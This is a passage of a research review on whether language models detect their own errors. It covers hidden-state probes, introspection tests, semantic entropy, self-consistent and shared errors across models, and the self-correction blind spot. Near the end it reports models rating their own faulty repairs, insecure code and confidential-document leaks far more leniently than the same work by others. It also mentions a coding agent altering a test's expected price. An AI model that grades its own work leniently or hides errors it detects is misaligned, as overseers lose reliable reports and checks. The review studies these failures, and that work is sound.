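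Researchers first replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average over many other answers. This almost eliminated error detection, reducing d′ to 0.09. They then restored the original activations only at the line break, in one middle layer. This raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

However, removing the line-break activations from an otherwise normal run made no difference. The last piece of the answer seems to carry the same signal, because removing both sets of activations did more damage in some layers than removing that piece's alone. Probes could also predict the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

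So the activations at the line break can support error detection, but the model does not depend on them. They may also carry the answer itself along with an assessment of it. In that case, restoring them would partly give the model back the answer it was supposed to check.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order system of confidence. Their results are strong evidence against a purely first-order account of the verdicts. But a postdecisional process can also reject an earlier choice, simply because the model keeps computing after the answer is complete. To distinguish a second-order system from a postdecisional one, researchers would need to test whether the model uses the fact that it gave an answer as evidence about that answer, as people seem to do.

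### Errors that show inside but not in words

Gemma's verdict on its own answer mostly followed the internal signal. Other researchers have found activations that predict an error even when the answer sounds confident.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. They trained a probe on 100 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether the final answer was wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 other problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.67, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Agreement among five sampled answers gave 0.82, but this method can't flag an error the model repeats every time.

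After the first step of reasoning, the probe predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier that counted the words in that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A probe that predicts failure before any mistake appears may be detecting that the problem is hard for the model. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing several solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions got higher error scores than correct ones (0.48 against 0.28 on average), but only 18 problems had both kinds of solution. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was slight. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, correct solutions scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

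The 0.95 is also the best case. On new problems, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. For the largest models, Yuan and colleagues report only cross-validation results on the 100 training problems, which they also used to choose the best layer. In a separate analysis of 89 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored only 0.80 even when it could use the whole solution.

How much appears hidden also depends on how well the comparison method analyzes the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a text-based detector in two models. The probe scored 0.81 in both, while the text-based detector scored 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Using the activations helped, but much less than in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. A better text-based method may detect some of what a simple word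 count misses.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some versions, replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong number. A probe could tell whether the conversation contained such an error with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer.

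When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models almost always chose the top or bottom of the scale, and answers at either end were about equally likely to be wrong. The models' activations therefore reflected the false number without showing whether the models would recover from it. However, the researchers had inserted these errors, and a model's own errors may be harder to detect because they follow from what the model has computed.

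The model's training may never have connected the signal to what it says about its confidence. That is a simpler explanation than the one the word "concealed" suggests, which is that the model could report the signal but holds it back. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about behaviour, that models can often estimate in advance whether they will solve a problem but don't use the estimate.

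### From detection to repair

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to get better answers by using a probe to spot wrong ones, but had little success.

They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the model's activations, which raised accuracy by at most four percentage points and sometimes lowered it. They also had Qwen2.5-3B write 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose one. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems, but the chosen solution was correct for 62%, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.

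Asking the model to try again lowered its accuracy from 60% to 57%. Even when the researchers used the true answers to decide which solutions needed another attempt, accuracy rose only to 61%. In the fourth experiment, they blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend made the model's output incoherent, which reduced accuracy on those problems from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it indicates errors but can't correct them. The blending experiment only weakly supports this, because activations from one solution may not fit the text of another. The conclusion is compatible with the work on Gemma, where restoring activations restored error detection, because a signal can lead a model to reject an answer without containing information that would help it find another. In Gemma, the activations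 affected whether the model said Y or N, whereas Yuan and colleagues wanted them to produce better mathematics.

Several other results fit this explanation:

- *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the activations of a small Qwen model predict whether its code will work before it has written any. Of 266 tasks that the model failed at first, it solved only 20 within its limit of five attempts.
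- *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) covers models that fill in blanks across a text and can later reopen a position. In number puzzles, probes could locate the wrong cells, but having the model predict those cells again rarely fixed them.
- Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models hints about where their error was, and every model did worse with the hints.

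Repair is more promising when the activations contain the right answer. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has the key and Ben has the map, and the model answers "key" when asked what Ben has. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines errors like this, in which the model mixes up who has what. On average, a probe recovered the correct item from the activations more often than a baseline did, even when the model had given the wrong one. Using the recovered information to change the output of eight models raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points.

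The task was artificial, with one-word answers that were all in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about mathematics or code. But it helps to explain why a model can detect an error and still fail to repair it. Like the participants who pressed the flankers' key without seeing a target, a model may have grounds for rejecting an answer without having the correct one.

### Is this introspection?

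Researchers disagree about whether language models can introspect, so a model that rejects its own answer may not be introspecting. Much of the disagreement concerns a different kind of experiment.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern of activations that represents a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Some models could sometimes detect the thought and identify the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, though Lindsey stresses that the ability was highly unreliable.

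In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its answers denied the injection, but its activations showed clear signs of it, which faded in the last layers. A model's reports can also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

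Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success at such tasks may come from noticing that something is odd. They added a condition in which they tampered with the prompt and left the activations alone. A model that was inspecting its own activations should be able to distinguish the two kinds of tampering, but the three open models they tested could not do so reliably. (They had no access to the Claude model in the original experiment.)

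Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Models can do this, but classifiers that saw only the sentences did equally well, so success may not depend on access to the model's own internal state. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of a sentence no longer gave them away, the models' performance fell close to chance.

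In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard for introspection that would exclude such cases. Introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They tested models on their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model might guess that its temperature is high because its text is erratic, but anyone else could make the same guess from the same text.

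Singh and colleagues call a process introspection only if it takes another of the model's computations as its subject. Privileged access is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses the model's activations, including the one that decides whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that behavioural tests alone cannot demonstrate introspection in this sense.

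In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller repeated many of the injection experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection. Outsiders cannot properly examine the models that are the most plausible candidates for real introspection, so he puts the burden of proof on researchers who can.

Gemma's 78 correct rejections per 1,000 questions would be just as useful if it had read its answers as an outside reader would, and the evidence suggests that it did something similar. It could also check answers written by another model, and the probes trained on its own answers worked on those too. Assessing how well an answer fits a question would explain both results, and it requires no access to how the model arrived at the answer.

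The dispute affects what researchers can conclude from calling Gemma's confidence "second-order". Fleming and Daw use the term for a judgement about a decision when the judgement uses partly different evidence from the decision itself, and they point out that judging someone else's decision works the same way. Singh and colleagues use it for a process that monitors the system's own computations. Gemma's verdicts are closer to Fleming and Daw's meaning, and Kumaran and colleagues did not test for this kind of self-monitoring.

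Probes don't rely on self-reports, so doubts about introspection don't affect their accuracy, but they can still pick up surface cues. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this by predicting Gemma's verdicts from the words and lengths of the questions and answers, and reached an AUROC of only 0.564. That makes simple cues an unlikely explanation, though having a capable model predict the verdicts from the same text would have been a harder test. The claim by Yuan and colleagues that models are "aware" of their errors is more open to doubt, because a probe can predict failure even if the model doesn't represent that it has failed.

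The objection matters most when someone asks a model about its past state. If the coding agent in the online shop says it knew the test was right when it changed the expected price, it may have worked that out from the transcript, as any reader could.

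## Errors a model repeats every time

Users can look for errors by asking a model to judge its answer, or by asking the original question several times and checking whether the answer changes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers tend to vary when they are guessing and stay the same when they have learned the correct answer. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer every time.

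### Measuring disagreement

Comparing the answers word by word would give false alarms. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, different phrasings of one correct answer make a model look uncertain when it isn't. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sets out the steps. A researcher samples several answers, and a smaller language model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The researcher then computes

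semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose someone asks a model 15 times which of the widely used structural metals is the lightest. (It is magnesium.) The model answers aluminium eight times, magnesium five times and titanium twice. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(8/15 · ln 8/15 + 5/15 · ln 5/15 + 2/15 · ln 2/15) ≈ 0.97

Fifteen different answers would give the maximum, about 2.71. A value of 0.97 is a reasonable sign that the model's answer is unreliable, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right.

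Now suppose the model outputs "aluminium" all 15 times. The only group has a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. Fifteen correct answers would also give zero, so entropy can't distinguish this error from knowledge. The same would be true of an endorsed failure, because a model that judges an act to be right has no internal conflict to make its answers vary.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who extended semantic entropy in 2024, already treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the arbitrary guesses that the method was meant to catch.

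### Self-consistent errors

The aluminium answer is a real example from *Too Consistent to Detect*, in which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such an answer a self-consistent error. To find these errors, they first recorded the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most probable next word. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

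Tan and colleagues found web pages that call aluminium the lightest structural metal, so the model's error may be a mistaken belief learned from its training data. In another case, a model said that the moon is new when the Earth is between it and the sun, which confuses a new moon with a full one. These are individual cases, and Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes such errors in general.

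They counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, using trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). The counts for six of the models on TriviaQA show the trend:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
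| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or become more frequent as models grow. This is slightly too strong, because the largest Llama model makes fewer of them than the 8B version. But its inconsistent errors fell much faster, so repeated sampling misses a larger share of the errors that remain.

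### What other checks can still find

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
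| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agree. It can even do worse than guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. If every error has an entropy of zero and the samples disagree on 8% of the correct answers, only correct answers have entropy above zero, and the AUROC is 0.46.

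The drop from 0.76 to 0.63 is more informative, since the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require the model to approve of it afterwards. Self-critique works less well when the model gives the same wrong answer consistently. Across four models and both sets of questions, self-critique scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. The evaluation signal that lets a model reject some of its answers seems to help less with these errors.

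The probes also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same set of questions, they scored between 0.75 and 0.86 across the four models. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. So even when a model's answers all agree, its activations can contain signs that the answers are wrong.

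This is further evidence against the strong claim, but it doesn't prove that the model represents its answer as false. The probes may partly have learned which questions are hard for the model, but the one trained on trivia still scored 0.73 on science questions, which suggests it learned something more general. The comparison with self-critique is also uneven, because nobody trained the model to answer the question about truth.

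### Unanimous answers can hide competition

A model can give the same answer 15 times in a row even if it assigns some probability to another answer. Suppose each answer is a single word, and the model gives aluminium a probability of 0.8 and magnesium 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from these probabilities unchanged, so the chance of 15 aluminiums in a row is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This raises aluminium's probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and the chance of 15 in a row to about 40%.

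In some self-consistent errors, the model may therefore give substantial probability to more than one answer, even though sampling doesn't show it. *HACK* (2025) found confident errors at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1, but more at 0.5. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measured the probabilities directly in nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to an answer. Sometimes the model chose a wrong answer because the correct answer's probability was split across several spellings, such as "Saint" and "St", while the wrong answer had only one spelling.

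Those figures cover wrong answers in general, and the proportion is probably lower among self-consistent errors. Still, a test of the strong claim on errors without conflict should check the probabilities as well as the samples.

### Confident errors in newer models

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training then turns it into an assistant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after this further training on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model had given its words an average probability of at least 0.95. Before the further training, the models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. Afterwards they made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

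When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, 68% of the confident errors came back identical. Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 before the further training and 0.51 after it. They also tried five remedies that didn't involve retraining, including asking the models to correct themselves. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

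They also report that the models' activations contained no early sign of these errors. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations in each layer into a prediction of the next word, and found that confident errors and confident correct answers took shape at about the same depth, in the last layers. A trained probe can pick up any pattern that goes with errors, including patterns that don't correspond to a word, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results from probes.

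Reasoning before answering has a mixed effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each model could be compared with itself. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers and three of them are the same, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, and the score is 0.3. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised the larger model's average score from 0.30 to 0.49. The score rose in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions.

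Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user would normally prefer the reasoning model, but agreement among its answers is less reassuring.

Agreement among a model's answers is less reassuring when the questions are hard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some of the agreement reflected the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority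 answer on only 56% of the questions tested.

### Reading a second model's activations

If a model's own activations give only a weak sign of a self-consistent error, another model's may give a stronger one. Tan and colleagues passed the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and trained a separate probe on the second model's activations. They then combined the two probe scores:

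score = (1 − λ) · (first model's probe) + λ · (second model's probe)

The weight λ ranges from 0, which uses only the first model, to 1, which uses only the second. The second model reads the answer once without generating any text, so the method takes much less compute than sampling answers from both.

For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5 14B raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The AUROC improved for all four models on both sets of questions.

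Much of the gain may come from using a model with more knowledge. In a test on errors by Qwen2.5 7B, the probe on its own activations scored 0.825. Tan and colleagues report in a preprint of the paper that a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and that combining the two added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the first model zero weight.

Smaller models provide better evidence that two models can complement each other. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813 alone, slightly below the first model's probe, but the two probes together scored 0.845. The smaller model's probe evidently detected some errors that the larger model's probe missed.

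The method depends on the two models making different errors. According to the preprint, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B consistently repeated an error. The published version's figures for Qwen2.5 7B range from 5.4% to 28.7%, depending on the second model and the questions. The highest figure came when the second model was also a Qwen model.

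These percentages understate how often a second model would be misled. The overlap counts only cases in which the second model also gives the wrong answer every time. If it gave the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, the case would not count, even though the model would be a poor judge of that answer.

### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

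These results are compatible with an overlap of 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a second model also gets wrong 30% of the questions the first model missed, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then shares 18% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also have fewer possible wrong answers than the open questions that Tan and colleagues used.

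Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, so a developer might choose a second model from another company. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

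More recent measurements cover other subjects:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often failed to select it.
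- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustments for extreme values and for the size of the quantity. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

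Part of the overlap may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will seem to share an error. The work on numerical estimates flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of its key, but removing those questions made little difference. Ding also found some doubtful answers in GPQA.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect from the correlations between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. On a version of GPQA without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

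Chen's result limits any system that has to choose one of the models' answers, since the system can't be right if every answer is wrong. It doesn't limit error detection in the same way, because a second model may fail to solve a problem and still recognise that the first model's solution is wrong. Detection is hardest when the second model would have given the same wrong answer.

Discussion between models can make a shared error worse. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had groups of models answer multiple-choice questions and revise their answers after seeing the others' votes. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that started mostly wrong reached it at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 made no difference, and mixed groups did worse than their best member. However, the models saw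 only votes and confidence levels, so they could not share arguments.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

A model can also be consistent in that it approves what it has just produced. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured this in ten models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (ICML, 2026). In one test, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had the same model solve it. In other tests, the model gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid. A score of 0 meant chance-level agreement, and 1 meant perfect agreement.

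Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher consistency scores more often repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimated that a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. High consistency may therefore be a drawback in a model that reviews its own work, although it sounds desirable because the review then applies the same standard as the original task.

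The evidence is limited. The pattern appeared only in comparisons between models, and a given model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the medical concepts it applied most consistently (p = 0.66). With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result. The link was also much weaker without one test, which measured whether a model would write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may tend to say yes, which would raise their consistency scores even if they had no stable grasp of the concepts.

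Even so, that test resembles a failure that matters in medicine. Models' advice on how urgently a patient needed care was often broadly right but left out warning signs or follow-up steps. If a model doesn't detect such an omission while writing an answer, it may well not detect it during review.

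## Why models miss in their own work what they catch elsewhere

Models repeat some errors because they have learned something false, and others despite knowing enough to catch them. Researchers can find the second kind by showing a model the same error in two places and checking whether it responds differently.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared how models handle an error in the user's message with how they handle the same error in their own reply. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model politely corrected the user. In the other version, the user only asks the question. Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and had the model continue from there, but it stopped writing without correcting the error.

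Tsui measured the difference with a score called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer. Suppose a model does so 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. Because the score is relative, a model with accuracies of 8% and 2.8% would have the same blind spot, although it would rarely correct the error in either place.

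Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning. The 2,047 problems came from three sets: trivial questions like the one above, school mathematics with errors that GPT-4.1 had introduced, and harder mathematics with genuine errors from language models' solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
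|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The effect also appears outside mathematics and in larger models. On puzzles that require tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the error was the user's, but 9.6% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4% on the three main sets.

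The two versions differ in more than the apparent author, so the result doesn't by itself show that models are blind to errors they think they made. When a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, the statement invites a response, and the model begins a new turn to give one. When the error is in the model's own reply, the answer already looks complete and nobody has asked for a review. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and so describes the effect as one of conversational role rather than authorship. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will correct itself unprompted, which is harder than checking an answer when asked.

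### What gets a correction started

When Tsui added just the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average (bottom row of the table). "But" and "However" also helped, but less. None of these words adds information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to solve it.

They do contain a hint that something is wrong, however. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that always changed its mind after "Wait" would do well there. The same habit would do damage in ordinary use, where many first answers are right. (Whether revision helps overall is a separate question, which depends on how often a model spoils good answers.)

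Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Most are polished answers in which nobody makes a mistake and then notices it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in several widely used collections of these examples, and the typical example contained none. In two of the three collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

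To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking its work rather than new facts about arithmetic.

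Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions in the activations of two models. For each problem, the activations at the last piece of the error can be recorded once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between them is a direction:

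d = average of (activations with the error in the reply − activations with the error in the user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply should make its internal state more like the one it would have if the user had made the error. If that state influences correction, the model should then correct more errors. Tsui compared this with subtracting a random direction of the same size. On school mathematics, with a multiple of three, the accuracies were:

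| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reply, activations unaltered | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Random direction subtracted | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| Role direction subtracted | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

The models' internal representation of who is speaking affects whether they correct an error, but in this test it accounts for less than half of the gap. Pushing the activations harder raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.8%. However, pushing them equally hard in the opposite direction also raised accuracy slightly, which makes the result harder to interpret.

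"Wait" seems to work differently, because it barely moves the activations along this direction. A model can apparently start correcting itself either because it treats the text as someone else's or because it has just written a word that usually comes before rechecking. The evidence on activations comes from only two models of seven to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

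### A theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They represent a model's processing as a matrix that describes how a small disturbance in its activations grows or fades as it writes. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is roughly the factor by which the most persistent disturbance changes each time the matrix is applied. They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error in its own output then never dies away. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" starts a correction if its relative effect on the activations exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

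The theory has serious problems. To show that it explains the success of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, but their own theorem implies that there is no blind spot at that value. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word should work. In their proof of the threshold, they also derive the opposite condition, that the word's effect must be small, and then reverse it.

More basically, the theory's distinction does not fit Tsui's experiment. The theory treats an external error as words in the prompt and an internal error as a disturbance in the activations, but in the experiment both errors are words the model reads, and they differ only in whose turn they appear in.

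The experiments Petrova and Vejsiu report don't support their explanation. Their main results give blind spots of 64.5% without a remedy and 6.9% with "Wait", which match Tsui's published figures for 14 models. But they tested only four text models, and the blind spots they list for those four average 35.7%. For now, Tsui's explanation based on training data has much better support.

### Errors the models made themselves

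The errors in Tsui's main experiment were planted, mostly in problems the models could solve. A model's own errors are different because they occur on problems it has already failed once.

Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. If the models had merely failed to apply what they knew, they should have corrected many of these errors there. They reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. When the errors were in the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65% of those planted in school mathematics problems, but from only 10% of its own errors in a collection of mathematics problems that included very hard competition problems. Without the two hardest sets, it still recovered from only 12% of its own errors.

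Out of 100 of its own errors that a model leaves uncorrected, it would fix only 4 to 11 if it treated them as the user's. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of its own mistakes a model could fix with more attention.

Missing knowledge is the most obvious explanation for the remaining errors. If a model solves a competition problem incorrectly because it doesn't know a theorem, it still won't know the theorem when a user presents the same solution. In the terms used for human error, these are closer to mistakes than to slips.

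But the experiment doesn't establish that the models lacked the knowledge in every remaining case. Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the correct final answer, so rejecting the solution without finding a better one, as Gemma often did with its trivia answers, would count as a failure. A model might also catch more errors with more time or a better prompt. Tsui therefore describes 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

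### A lenient judge of its own work

Tsui's models received no request to check anything. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models directly to rate a piece of work, and changed only where in the conversation it appeared. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

- In a fresh context, the user presents the work in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
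- In the previous-turn arrangement, the work appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

The clearest results come from code, because tests can show which ratings were justified. Khullar and colleagues asked models to fix bugs in real software that a weaker model had failed to fix, then rate how likely each repair was to be correct. The ratings separated working repairs from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the repair was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Given 100 pairs of a working and a faulty repair, the model would rank about one pair wrongly in a fresh context and about 11 in the same turn.

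Most of the decline came from faulty repairs. The model's ratings of these rose more than its ratings of working repairs.

This is cleaner evidence than the planted-error experiment that models have judgement they don't apply. The faults are the model's own, and the same model judges the same repair each time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it does worse in some arrangements. This evidence also makes the earlier result of 4.3% to 10.8% look less discouraging. Khullar and colleagues used larger models and asked them only to recognise a bad repair, not to produce a good one.

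The remaining settings concerned harm. In one, the researchers added code comments that encouraged unsafe programming and kept only the cases where the model complied. In one comparison, the model was five times as likely to approve the resulting insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In another setting, an assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

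The model was more lenient when the code was part of its own side of the conversation. Simply telling it who had written the code made little difference. In a fresh context, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody.

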